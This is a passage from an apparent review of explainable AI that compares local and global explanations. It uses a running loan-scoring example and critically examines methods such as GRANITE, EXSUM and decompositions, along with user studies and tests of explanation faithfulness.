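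*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups in which different explanations agree. One comparison is between individual curves and a partial dependence curve. An individual curve shows how the output for one person would change if one input changed, and the partial dependence curve is the average of everybody's individual curves. For the lender, each individual income curve rises by either 0.5 or 0.1 points per £1,000, while the average curve rises by 0.42. GRANITE tries many ways of splitting the population in two, keeps the one that leaves the least disagreement, and repeats this within each part. For the lender, one split by credit history would remove the disagreement about income.

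Real models need more splits. Herbinger and colleagues applied GRANITE to models that predicted hourly bicycle hire in Washington, D.C. For one model, the disagreement between individual and average curves fell to 30% of its original size after one level of splits, 12% after two and 4% after three. Across all the models and types of disagreement they tested, between 2% and 16% remained after three levels. One split separated working days, when hire peaked at rush hour, from other days, when it peaked in the afternoon. An average curve for the hour of the day would have mixed the two patterns.

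Three levels can produce eight groups, about as many as most people could follow. Herbinger and colleagues say their method works best when effects change abruptly. If the weight of income rose gradually with the length of an applicant's credit history, the lender would need many groups or have to accept some error within each.

Other methods define regions by the decisions they lead to. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) looks for a region where inputs lead to a given result with high probability, while inputs outside it lead to a different result. Its tests include two credit datasets. The region "an ordinary history, an income under £42,000 and a debt ratio of 40% or more" would not qualify as an explanation of the lender's refusals, because the lender also refuses many applicants who fall outside it.

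*Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (2023) lists three ways to explain a model's behaviour for a chosen group: train a new model on the group's data and explain that, combine the existing model's predictions for the group, or combine the explanations of its members. Training a new model is risky if the aim is to explain a decision already made. A model trained only on short-history applicants might give income a weight of 0.3 because income predicts repayment well in that group. That could be useful to the lender, but it would misinform an applicant whose income had a weight of 0.1 in the original decision.

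### Separating main effects from interactions

Hiabu and colleagues calculate both views from the same parts. They write the model's output as a sum:

f(x) = m₀ + Σₖ mₖ(xₖ) + Σⱼ﹤ₖ mⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + …

Here m₀ is a constant. Each *main effect* mₖ depends on one input, and each *interaction* mⱼₖ depends on two inputs and covers what their main effects leave out. Further terms cover interactions between three or more inputs. The same output can be divided in many ways, so Hiabu and colleagues add a condition that permits only one. In the loan example, it makes every part average zero, apart from the constant. The parts for the two refused applicants are:

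| Part | Ordinary history | Short history |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 48 | 48 |
| Income | −4.2 | −4.2 |
| Debt ratio | −4 | −4 |
| Credit history | 0 | 0 |
| Income and history together | −0.8 | +3.2 |
| Score | 39 | 43 |

The partial dependence curve for an input is m₀ + mₖ. For income, it is 48 + 0.42 × (income − 40), which is the global account. A person's Shapley value, calculated by setting inputs at model level, is the main effect plus an equal share of each interaction:

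φₖ = mₖ + ½ Σⱼ mⱼₖ + …

An interaction between three inputs contributes a third of its value to each, and so on. For the short-history applicant, income gets −4.2 + 1.6 = −2.6, as before. The table is more informative than that one number because it shows that a low income usually lowers the score by 4.2 points, and that this applicant's short history offsets 3.2 of them. Two people with the same income always have the same main effect for income, so any difference in how income affects their scores appears as an interaction.

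The decomposition can also show what would happen if the lender stopped using an input. Hiabu and colleagues propose removing every part that involves a protected characteristic, such as gender. If a regulator made the lender remove the parts that involve credit history, the formula would become 48 + 0.42 × (income − 40) − 0.4 × (debt ratio − 30). The global account would then be true for everyone, and both applicants would score 39.8.

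The main drawback is the number of parts. A model with 20 inputs can have 20 main effects, 190 interactions between pairs, 1,140 between triples, and more than a million parts in total. Exact calculation is practical only for models that combine a few inputs at a time, such as sums of small decision trees. Even then, a recipient could hardly read 190 interactions, and the short-history applicant needs only one of them, so someone has to choose which ones to show.

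### Placing one case in the global picture

A global explanation is useful to an applicant only if they can tell which part of it applies to them. *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (2024) describes a way to find that part using rules. A program first builds a global set of rules that imitates the model. For a new case, it shows the rules that cover the case and give the model's decision, or only the best of them. It can also show rules that cover the case but give the opposite decision.

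The contradictory rules are worth showing. The ordinary applicant who earns £45,000 and has a debt ratio of 40% gets the loan, although the badly merged rule would refuse anyone with those figures. If the program shows this rule beside one that approves ordinary applicants who earn at least £42,000 and have a debt ratio of 40% or less, a loan officer can see that the merged rule is unreliable for such people. Sometimes no rule covers a case, and GLocalX defaults to the most common decision, which explains nothing about the person.

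The program can draw the applicant's own curve over the average one. For the short-history applicant, the average curve rises by 4.2 points per £10,000 of income and their own rises by one point. A letter could convey this in two sentences: "For most applicants, an extra £1,000 of income adds half a point. Because you have a short credit history, it adds a tenth of a point for you."

### Testing a summary against the cases

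People often form a general view of a model after looking at a few local explanations. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, propose writing such a view down as a rule about attributions and then testing it on many cases. The rule specifies which inputs it applies to and the range in which their attributions should fall. Three measures describe its quality:

- *Coverage*: the share of inputs to which the rule applies.
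- *Validity*: among those inputs, the share whose attributions fall in the predicted range.
- *Sharpness*: one minus the probability that an attribution picked at random would fall in that range. A rule that predicts almost any value has a sharpness close to zero.

For the lender, the rule "each extra £1,000 of income adds 0.5 points" covers all applicants but is valid for 80% of them. The rule "each extra £1,000 of income adds between 0.1 and 0.5 points" is valid for all of them but less precise. Separate rules for the two kinds of credit history are fully valid and as precise as the first rule.

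Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, the word "memorable" had an attribution of 0.48, so a reader might conclude that all words at least as positive would have attributions at least as high. This rule covered 1.6% of words and was valid only 3.1% of the time. To make it valid 90% of the time, they had to lower the limit from 0.48 to −0.01, which reduced the rule's sharpness from 99.8% to 28.6%. The revised rule supports only the weaker conclusion that very positive words rarely count against a positive verdict.

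Even with ten explanations, only one of the general rules was valid more than 80% of the time, and it was about common words such as "the" and "of". Rules based on cases chosen by SP-LIME were generally less valid than rules based on randomly chosen cases, because SP-LIME under-represented common words. A diverse set of cases is useful for discovering what a model can do, but it doesn't fairly represent the model's usual behavior.

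Zhou and colleagues then spent about three hours writing a better summary, using a program that adjusted the ranges. The summary's nine rules covered every word and were valid for 89.4% of words in new reviews. But the sharpness was only 26.2%, so a random attribution would have fallen in the predicted range about 74% of the time. The summary therefore beat chance by about 15 percentage points. Müller and colleagues' 2025 tests of CFIRE also used new cases, but they measured whether rules predicted the model's decisions, which is easier than predicting its attributions.

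Even a fully valid ExSum rule can mislead readers about the model, because it is tested against attributions. If the attributions were Shapley values, a rule that credits short-history applicants' incomes with 0.26 points per £1,000 would pass perfectly, although the formula gives them 0.1 points per £1,000.

### When the two views contradict each other

When an input affects people differently, local and global explanations can disagree even though both are correct, as the lender's do. Showing the interaction or splitting the population into groups resolves the disagreement.

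Local and global explanations can also disagree because they fill in missing inputs differently. In the earlier example in which applicants gave their income twice, a local attribution that conditions on observed inputs assigns −2.5 to the tax return, which the model doesn't use. A partial dependence curve, which sets inputs instead of conditioning on them, is flat for the tax return. An applicant who saw both would reasonably ask whether the lender had used the tax return. The lender can prevent this disagreement by filling in missing inputs the same way for both explanations.

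If the local and global explanations conflict, one of them may be wrong. A rule set that matches the model's decisions in 86% of cases gives a different decision in the other 14%, so a rejected applicant could receive a global rule under which they should have got the loan. A program can easily catch this by applying the global rules to each case before sending the explanation. If the rules give a different decision from the model, the lender should at least say in the letter that the case is an exception.

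Calculating the local and global explanations from one exact decomposition guarantees that they are consistent, but not that either is suitable. Average Shapley values also agree with the individual values by construction, yet both overstate the effect of income for applicants with short histories.

Sufficient sets of inputs give another kind of guarantee. A set is sufficient for a decision if its values determine that decision whatever the other inputs are. For an ordinary applicant with an income under £10,000, income and history are sufficient. A globally sufficient set must determine every decision, and for this lender it also includes debt. A globally sufficient set is also sufficient for each individual, so the local and global explanations cannot conflict, but it may include more inputs than the individual's explanation needs.

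The longer, global answer can be easier to compute. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that, when the calculation uses the distribution of cases in a dataset, a program can efficiently find a global set with no unnecessary inputs, even for neural networks. Finding such a set for a single decision remains NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) reports a similar gap for the smallest set. Under certain assumptions about the data, a greedy program can find a global set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest, but no such guarantee is possible for a local set. A lender with a complicated model may therefore find it easier to list what matters across all its decisions than to give one applicant the shortest sufficient reason for theirs.

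## Does giving both help people? The user studies

The case for joining local and global explanations depends on the claim that someone who gets both will understand a model, or make decisions, better than someone who gets only one. The lender with two formulas shows why this might be true. The average effect of income and an explanation of an ordinary applicant's refusal would both mislead someone with a short credit history. A short text giving both the usual effect and the exception should prevent these mistakes, if the recipient reads all of it and applies the right part.

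People don't always do that, so the claim needs testing. A fair test gives one group local explanations, another global explanations and a third both. It also sets a task with right answers, because people may like a longer explanation without learning more from it. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 user studies and concluded that explanations improve people's sense of understanding but have mixed effects on what they actually understand. Few studies meet all the conditions of a fair test. Many give each person only one kind of explanation, so they can show which kind is better for a task but not whether to combine them.

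### Saying how a recommender should improve

In *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Radensky, Downey and colleagues (2021) directly tested the combination of local and global explanations in Semantic Sanity, a program that recommends computer science papers. The user picks a few papers on a topic, and the program learns which words and phrases to look for. Its global explanation lists the 80 terms most related to the user's feed of recommendations. Its local explanation gives two to four terms that explain why it recommended a particular paper.

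In the first experiment, 30 researchers spent up to 15 minutes making a feed more relevant to their interests. Fifteen did this twice, once with only global explanations and once with only local ones, and the other 15 did it once with both. Afterwards they rated their agreement with nine statements on a seven-point scale. Those who had both kinds of explanation agreed more strongly that they could explain how they would like the system to behave when its recommendations were not completely relevant (p = 0.015 compared with global explanations alone, p = 0.030 compared with local ones alone).

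Those figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Nine statements and three conditions make about 25 comparisons, so one or two would probably have p-values below 0.05 even if the explanations made no difference. Radensky and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows, and none of their results remained significant. The combination may still help, because an experiment with 15 people per group can reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation, which is very large for a change in wording or layout.

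The statement also measured confidence, and nobody checked whether the people with both explanations could describe a better recommender. They also did not use the two kinds equally. They opened a local explanation only 2.7 times on average, compared with 9.3 times for people who had no global one, and nine of the 30 participants said they forgot the local explanations or rarely used them. The layout may partly explain this, since people with both kinds could open only one local explanation at a time.

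The second experiment had another 30 researchers and fixed several of these problems. Radensky and colleagues chose the topics themselves, displayed the two kinds of explanation separately, and set tasks with right answers:

- *Spotting bad recommendations*: participants said which of six recommended papers were relevant and how confident they were. Three of the six were mistakes.
- *Anticipating missed papers*: participants ranked three new papers as they thought the program would. One was a relevant paper that the program wrongly placed near the bottom.
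- *Suggesting improvements*: participants again rated whether they could explain how to make the system more relevant.

None of these differed significantly between the groups. The researchers then ran an unplanned analysis of how long people had taken. On one of the two topics, misinformation on social media, people with both explanations spotted bad recommendations more slowly than people with only global (p = 0.020) or only local explanations (p = 0.045). They also took longer over the missed papers than people with only global explanations (p = 0.018). These comparisons involve 22 people in three groups, and the other topic showed no such pattern. Reading two explanations plausibly takes longer than reading one, but when the researchers imposed time limits in a small follow-up, no group was evidently better at finding the program's mistakes.

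Paper recommendations may be a poor place to look for a benefit. Radensky and colleagues point out that a researcher can often judge a paper from its title, without an explanation. Applicants who are refused have no comparable way to judge the decision.

The paper concludes that giving both kinds of explanation "ensures" that users best understand how the recommender can improve. This is stronger than its data justify, because the first experiment's result did not survive correction and the second experiment did not reproduce it. The paper also describes an earlier experiment, by Tobias Huber and co-workers, as finding that people with both kinds of explanation did better than people with either alone, but that experiment had no group with local explanations alone.

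### Working out what a program prioritises

Huber and colleagues showed 133 people short videos of programs playing Pacman. The programs had learned to play through reinforcement learning, by trying actions and learning which ones earned the most reward. A selection of moments from the game served as the global explanation. As a local explanation, some participants also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influenced each move.

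The researchers had good reason to leave out a group given only local explanations. Someone has to choose which moments to explain, and people already learn something from that choice about how the program behaves in general. Likewise, a loan officer who has read explanations of ten refusals has begun to form a global picture, accurate or not, of how the lending program decides.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports that the saliency maps did not help people much. A saliency map shows what a program attends to, but it is hard to infer from this how it affects the program's decisions. The new study replaced the maps with *reward decomposition*, a bar chart that divides the reward a program expects from an action into its sources. For a simulated car, the bars showed how much of the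 expected reward came from speeding up, changing lanes or keeping to the right-hand lane.

For the global part, Septon and colleagues used HIGHLIGHTS, a method that picks out the moments when the choice of action matters most. For the car, it measures this as follows:

importance of a moment = expected reward of the best action − expected reward of the worst action

Some participants saw these decisive moments and others saw moments picked at random, which are mostly routine. Half of each group also saw the bars. The final samples were 127 people in the car study and 159 in the Pacman study. For each pair of goals, such as speeding up and keeping right, participants had to say whether the program prioritised one or was indifferent.

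The bars made people significantly more accurate in both settings. Showing decisive moments instead of random ones helped only in Pacman, and only among people who had no bars. Among people who had bars, the choice of moments made no significant difference overall. Most of the benefit therefore came from the local explanation, and combining it with the global one did no better than using the local one alone.

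The global part seemed to help more when a program valued two goals similarly. One car earned eight points for speeding up and five for changing lanes, and one Pacman program valued eating blue ghosts only slightly more than eating ordinary pills. The table shows how often people ranked these goals correctly.

| What people saw | Car | Pacman |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 18% | 12% |
| Decisive moments | 26% | 30% |
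| Random moments with bars | 44% | 20% |
| Decisive moments with bars | 55% | 31% |

For the car, the combination did 11 points better than bars with random moments. But the 95% confidence intervals, 41–69% and 34–54%, overlap widely, and the researchers singled out these cases after finding no overall difference. In Pacman, decisive moments alone did as well as the combination, so the bars apparently added nothing there. A benefit in close cases is plausible, because a preference that isn't visible in routine moments can show when two goals conflict, but it still needs a study designed to test it.

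Two features of the design also favoured the bars or made the comparison less clear. Participants with bars saw still images, while the others saw videos. Participants could also almost read the answer off the chart, and Septon and colleagues suggest that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well. This is a little like showing applicants an attribution of −5 for income and −4 for debt, then asking which had the larger effect. For the car, confidence and satisfaction did not differ between the groups, but accuracy did, so asking only for opinions would not have revealed the main result.

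### Judging whether a decision is fair

Some tasks involve judging both the case and the system. Someone assessing a prediction for unfairness may want to know whether race affected this defendant's result and whether it affects results generally. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested how explanations influence such judgements in *Explaining Models*.

Their starting point was work from 2018 by Reuben Binns and co-workers, who wrote four styles of explanation by hand for invented decisions and found no clear winner. The styles explained different cases, which made them hard to compare. Dodge and colleagues instead had a program write all four for the same cases, using a model that predicted reoffending from the COMPAS data. Two styles were global and two were local:

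- *Weights* (global): plus and minus signs showing how much each characteristic raises or lowers the predicted risk.
- *Group statistics* (global): the percentage of past defendants with each characteristic who reoffended.
- *Changes* (local): which changes to this defendant's characteristics would reverse the prediction.
- *Similar cases* (local): what happened to past defendants with the same or similar characteristics.

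Each of 160 online participants saw one explanation style and rated the fairness of six predictions. Two of the six predictions would have been different if the defendant had been of another race. Half of the participants saw predictions from a model trained on the original data, and the rest saw predictions from one trained on data the researchers had adjusted to reduce racial bias.

People rated predictions as less fair when race had made the difference, and this gap was wider with local explanations. The evidence that the gap varied by explanation style is moderate, with p = 0.07 for the overall test and p = 0.02 for the clearest single contrast, between changes and weights. This contrast arises because an explanation of changes shows readers directly that a defendant of another race would have got a different prediction. The list of weights has only a plus sign beside "African-American",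 so readers have to work out for themselves whether this defendant was close enough to the threshold for race to matter.

Participants' own views also affected the results. A third thought that considering race was fair, or neither fair nor unfair, and this group did not rate the model trained on the original data as less fair than the adjusted one. People who already trusted machine learning rated predictions as fairer when they saw global explanations. This is worrying if a global explanation is added to reassure people, because only about 67% of the model's predictions were right.

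Nobody in this experiment saw both local and global explanations, so it does not show that the combination works. It does suggest how an auditor might use them in turn. A local explanation can reveal that race decided one prediction, and the auditor would then need to know how often that happens. Dodge and colleagues found 23 such cases with the original data, all very close to the threshold, in a test set of about a thousand. An auditor who read a few randomly chosen explanations could easily miss them all. Neither of the global styles would have helped much, because neither counts the cases that race decided, which a useful second explanation would have to do.

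### Understanding a prediction about one's health

*Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations of a patient's risk of heart disease. The models were decision trees, in which the answers to a series of questions about a patient lead to a prediction. The local explanation gave the rule that applied to the patient. For example, a Mr Bender was at high risk because he had an unhealthy weight and drank heavily, even though he was not a heavy smoker and did not have high cholesterol. The "global" explanation listed every rule that led to a high-risk prediction and then said which one Mr Bender met, so in effect it combined local and global explanation.

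The researchers analysed answers from 49 people, who each read both kinds of explanation at two levels of difficulty. The participants also read a list of inputs with positive Shapley values. All measures in the table run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Local, easy | Local, hard | Global, easy | Global, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the prediction completely | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Shows how the model would treat another patient | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
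| Is too long | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Errors in choosing the important features | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

Participants found the combined text longer than necessary but no more complete, and they made more than twice as many errors after reading it. The error result is weaker evidence against giving both than it looks, because part of it comes from the scoring. The correct answer after a local explanation was the set of features in the patient's own rule, but after a global one it was every feature in the tree. Someone who read the longer text, understood that Mr Bender met the fourth rule, and selected only the features in that rule would have been scored as making several errors. The explanations also came from different trees, so the text was not the only difference.

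The ratings for another patient are more revealing. People who had read only one rule were about as sure as those who had read the longer text that they knew how the model would treat someone else, even though a single rule gives almost no information about patients who do not meet it. An applicant who generalises from an ordinary refusal to a short-history one makes the same mistake. This is a good reason to add some global information, even when recipients feel they do not need it. The researchers did not ask anyone to predict another patient's result, so we do not know whether the longer text corrected the mistake.

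When Sivaprasad and colleagues grouped participants by their answers, 11 strongly preferred local explanations, 16 strongly preferred global ones, and 22 leaned slightly towards global ones. All three groups made more errors with global explanations. Letting recipients choose would please more of them, but they would not reliably choose the explanations they understand best.

### Deciding on loans and job applicants

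In the studies closest to automated lending, participants act as officials who receive advice from an AI system. A good explanation should help them follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. Researchers call following wrong advice "over-reliance."

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had participants make decisions about job candidates with an AI's help. Participants could request one of four kinds of explanation, depending on the study condition: a local explanation of the model, global statistics about its training data, local and global explanations of the model together, or a hybrid of statistics and model explanations. Accuracy and over-reliance on the AI did not differ significantly between the four kinds. Because participants had to request the explanations, they presumably made some decisions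 without one, which would make any real difference harder to detect. But officials may also skip explanations at work, so the test is realistic in this respect.

A second paper, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (2025), is more favourable to local explanations. Cau and Spano reanalysed data from 242 people who had taken part in the hiring study or a similar one about loans, comparing local attributions with what they call "model-centric" explanations. When the AI's advice was right, the odds of a correct decision were 1.46 times as high with local attributions. They describe this as a gain of about 6%, but their coefficients imply slightly more, with the rate of correct decisions rising from 49% to 59% when the AI reported low confidence and from 73% to 81% when it reported high confidence. The AI's confidence mattered more than the kind of explanation.

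This result is weaker evidence about local and global explanations than it seems. In the loan study, the "model-centric" explanations were Anchor rules, which give conditions that are enough for one particular decision, so both groups saw local explanations in different formats. The hiring comparison is also unclear, because the original paper's abstract mentions no purely global explanation, only one that combined local and global. If that was the comparison group, the reanalysis partly compared a local explanation alone with both kinds together, and the local explanation alone did better.

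An explanation that persuades people to follow the AI will raise their accuracy whenever the AI is right, so the real test is the cases where it is wrong. Cau and Spano examined 133 decisions in which the AI was wrong and reported low confidence. Local attributions reduced over-reliance among participants low in *need for cognition*, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys hard thinking, and increased it among those high in the trait (p = 0.041).

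The size of the effect is uncertain, because the percentages in the text do not match the published coefficients:

| Need for cognition and explanation | Over-reliance in the text | Over-reliance implied by the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Low, model-centric | 28% | 81% |
| Low, local | 11% | 62% |
| High, model-centric | 17% | 67% |
| High, local | 24% | 80% |

The directions agree, but a designer would respond very differently to an error rate of 11% than to one of 62%. The coefficients describe a baseline for the hiring task, so part of the gap might come from a difference between the two tasks, which the published table omits.

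The results of the full loan study are less encouraging. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, had 288 people decide on eight loan applications each, with no AI, with advice alone, or with advice and one of four styles of explanation. People were no more accurate with attributions than with the other kinds of AI assistance. Need for cognition did not significantly affect accuracy either. The advantage of local attributions appears only in the reanalysis, which excluded several groups and separated out the cases where the AI was right.

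### What the 2026 studies add

Three studies from 2026 are relevant to this question but don't answer it. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), 20 people, half of them novices, used software that offered two global explanations and one local one. Some generated and read the three in sequence, and the others generated them all together. Everyone received both kinds, so the study compares ways of presenting the combination. The comparison is useful because many of Radensky and colleagues' participants overlooked the local explanations, but with ten people in each group, it can reveal only very large differences.

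*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports on people who saw charts of a model's behaviour with explanations written by a language model. The explanations increased perceived understanding about equally for local and global charts (p = 0.80), and the gains in trust were almost identical. Each scenario used only one kind of chart, so nobody had to connect a local account with a global one. A language model might be good at explaining that connection, but the study did not test this.

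*XAI-Arena* (2026) used language models, not people, to rate explanations. Local methods scored higher for clarity, for suiting the task (4.20 against 3.61) and for helping someone act. Global methods scored higher for transparency and for faithfulness (4.91 against 4.08). If the same pattern held for people, there would be a good case for combining the two kinds. But a high rating for faithfulness does not show that an explanation is faithful, and the ratings do not show whether a person could use two explanations at once.

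### When a second explanation is worth adding

No study described here found a reliable overall advantage for giving people both local and global explanations. The direct tests were either small or found that the combination did no better than one of its parts. But their tasks often didn't require both. For example, participants who only had to identify a program's priorities could do so from the local bars. A second explanation is most likely to help when the first doesn't answer a question that the recipient needs to answer.

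A loan applicant with a short credit history who wants to reapply needs only a local explanation of what would have got them approved. If they want to know whether the lender treats them differently from other people, they also need a comparison with most applicants.

The comparison is much less useful to an ordinary applicant. Their own effect of half a point per £1,000 is close to the average of 0.42, so a second explanation would mostly repeat the first. A lender could therefore add the global sentence only when an applicant's own effects differ enough from the usual ones to change what they should expect. This rule is a judgement based on the example, and none of these studies tested it.

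Loan officers and auditors have a stronger case for getting both local and global explanations, because they move between single cases and the whole system. An officer deciding many cases needs to know where a pattern stops applying. An auditor who finds one refusal that depended on race needs to know how many others did. Even for them, more information can do harm. In the FCA's experiment on credit card decisions, adding the exact rule to an explanation made people less likely to challenge faulty logic. A lender should therefore give the officer the local explanation first, with a brief note on how the case differs from others, and provide the full global explanation only on request.

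## Measuring explanation quality when criteria conflict

The user studies asked people for their opinions, tested them on questions with right answers, or observed their decisions, and these measures often disagreed. A lender choosing between two refusal letters must therefore decide what to measure before it can tell which letter is better. None of the common instruments covers causes, the recipient's goal, and the link between local and global explanation together.

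### Checklists and satisfaction scales

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) offers two questionnaires that differ mainly in who answers them. The *goodness checklist* is for experts, who judge an explanation in advance and should not have built the system themselves. They answer seven yes-or-no questions about whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough and complete enough, whether it helps them use the system and understand how it works, and whether it shows how accurate and how trustworthy the system is. The *satisfaction scale* is for people who have already worked with the system. They rate their agreement with eight similar statements from 1 to 5, including that the explanation is "useful to my goals".

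The satisfaction scale measures how well the recipient thinks an explanation fits their goal. Experts using the checklist have to guess what the recipient needs. Neither questionnaire has items about causes, and most items concern how the system works in general, so a good explanation of a single refusal could score badly.

Both instruments also omit faithfulness. XAITK's *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, a guide to the expert questionnaire, says a good explanation is accurate about the thing it explains, but the accuracy questions in both instruments concern the system, not the explanation. An applicant who had recently changed jobs could therefore give full marks to the false letter about unstable employment.

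The evidence for the scale is thin. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 practitioners at a research meeting whether each proposed item was essential, useful or unnecessary. They dropped an item about irrelevant details because many people found it confusing, so no item penalises an explanation for being too long. Eight volunteers then rated "good" explanations written by experts and "bad" ones written by the researchers. One bad explanation was that computers predict a hurricane's path by looking up past hurricanes that began in the same place, which is false but plausible.

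The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30, a large difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The published scale has a maximum of 40, so the volunteers must have used a different version. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but this test can hardly establish that.

According to XAITK, data on the checklist's reliability would still be useful, and experts may well disagree. In the doctoral thesis *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy (2025) compared five explanation methods on the same students and models and found that they gave systematically different explanations. The expert educators Swamy consulted thought the explanations were useful for deciding what to do but disagreed about which ones to trust.

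### Comparing an explanation with a human-written one

Researchers who work with text often score explanations automatically by how much they overlap with a reference that a person has written or marked. Suppose the reference is an experienced loan officer's list of reasons for a refusal, which are income and debt, and a program lists debt and postcode. Half of the program's reasons are in the reference, and half of the reference's reasons are in the program's list, so the program's F1 score, which combines the two shares, is 0.5.

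A score based on agreement with a person's idea of a good reason can penalize an accurate explanation. If the model used the postcode and a person would not consider that a good reason, an explanation that correctly cites the postcode scores lower. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) describe the general problem in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*. If someone replaces a model with another that reaches the same decision differently, the old explanation remains just as plausible but is no longer faithful, and a score based only on the text cannot detect the change.

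Overlap scores also poorly measure what readers think. Schuff and colleagues studied systems that answer questions from Wikipedia articles and pick out the sentences that support each answer. A public leaderboard ranks these systems by how closely their answers and sentences match the ones people chose. The researchers tested ten real systems and five artificial ones, such as one that gave correct answers with random sentences. Seventy-five people each rated 25 answers from one system.

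Most correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings were below 0.5. Scores for the answers tracked people's judgements of whether the answers were correct, but no score for the explanations matched any particular human rating. Earlier studies also found weak correlations. One compared 11 automatic scores with people's ratings of clarity and informativeness. The best average correlation was 0.39, while the two human ratings correlated with each other at 0.82.

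The leaderboard score also seemed to become less informative as developers competed to raise it. Its correlation with human ratings fell from moderately positive to low or negative in later 12-month periods. Schuff and colleagues see this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The evidence for the decline is suggestive at best, because it comes from only ten real systems spread over several years. But a lender that rewarded staff for writing letters similar to an approved model letter could see a similar decline.

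### Testing what recipients can do

Tests with right answers come closest to measuring whether an explanation fits the recipient's goal. Hoffman and colleagues describe several. In a *prediction task*, people say what the system will do in new cases, how confident they are, and why. In a *glitch detection task*, they look for errors that researchers have planted in an explanation. Researchers can also ask people to explain the system in their own words, then count how many of an expert's points each answer includes.

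Prediction tasks can also test whether people have learned causes, but only with suitable cases. If refused applicants tend to drive older cars, someone who believes that the lender dislikes old cars will predict many ordinary cases correctly. Asking them to predict the outcomes for two applicants who differ only in their cars would reveal the mistake. Likewise, a test of whether someone has connected local and global explanation needs cases unlike their own. For example, an applicant with a short credit history could be asked to predict how £10,000 more income would affect their own application and that of someone with an ordinary history.

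Success at one task does not guarantee success at another. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour better, and another in which people controlled a simulated factory well while misunderstanding it. They recommend testing people on more than one task. This mattered in the FCA's credit card experiment, where the explanation that best helped people contest faulty logic was the worst at helping them work out what to change.

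Most tests check whether people have learned what an explanation contains. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) also tested whether people inferred things it left out. The study showed 200 participants four kinds of explanation: the model's structure, a picture of where its decisions change, a counterfactual, and a list of how important each input was. The models were simple enough for the explanations to be fully faithful. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about information it gave and one about information it left out.

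People understood the importance lists and pictures best, but also drew unsupported conclusions from them most often. They found counterfactuals and model structures harder to follow but over-interpreted them less. People who over-interpreted an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits. The link between clarity and over-interpretation is based on only four formats, which differed in other ways too, but it is a good reason not to treat ease of understanding as proof of quality.

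The refused applicant could likewise conclude from "With a debt ratio of 25% you would have got the loan" that income did not matter. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits and adding a complementary explanation. Here, one more sentence would be sufficient: "An income of £42,000 would also have been enough."

### Testing faithfulness by changing inputs

Faithfulness tests can be run without recipients, because a program changes some of the model's inputs and checks whether the output responds as the explanation implies. Since these changes are interventions, the tests can show whether an explanation identifies what causes the model's output. They cannot show what causes outcomes in the world, or whether anyone can understand or use the explanation.

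There are many such tests, and they can disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrote eight of them in a common form. Every test chooses which changed inputs to try, which responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The eight make three kinds of demand:

- *Correspondence*: an attribution's numbers should match the changes in output. One such test, *infidelity*, is the average of (predicted change − actual change)², so lower is better.
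- *Dependence*: changing the inputs that an explanation names should move the output. *Comprehensiveness* is the support for the decision that disappears when a program removes the named inputs, so higher is better.
- *Retained support*: the named inputs should be enough on their own. *Sufficiency* is the support that disappears when a program keeps only the named inputs, so lower is better.

Even with the lender's simple formula, two tests of an attribution can disagree. Compared with the average applicant, the refused applicant loses five points for income and four for debt. We can test two faulty attributions by checking each one's numbers and then replacing the input it ranks first with the average applicant's value.

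| Points lost, according to the attribution | Infidelity | Input ranked first | Points regained by replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 4.4, debt 4.6 | 0.36 | Debt | 4 |
| Income 9, debt 0 | 16 | Income | 5 |

Infidelity favours the attribution with nearly correct numbers. Comprehensiveness favours the one with badly wrong numbers because it puts the right input first.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also conflict when inputs interact. Suppose another lender takes six points off applicants who have both a short credit history and heavy card use, and five points off those with a missed payment, a court judgment or both. An applicant with all four problems would regain six points with a longer history, but an applicant whose only problem was a short history would lose none. Removing the missed payment would regain nothing, because the court judgment is enough for the five-point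 deduction, but an applicant whose only problem was a missed payment would still lose five points. Comprehensiveness therefore gives a higher score to a letter that names the short history, which is necessary for the six-point deduction, while sufficiency gives a higher score to one that names the missed payment, which is sufficient for the five-point deduction.

Shanklin and colleagues use an artificial model with four inputs to prove that tests of explanation quality can disagree. They give three attributions for the same output, and infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency each rank a different one first. The paper does not measure how often this happens with real models, so a lender cannot tell from it how likely the problem is.

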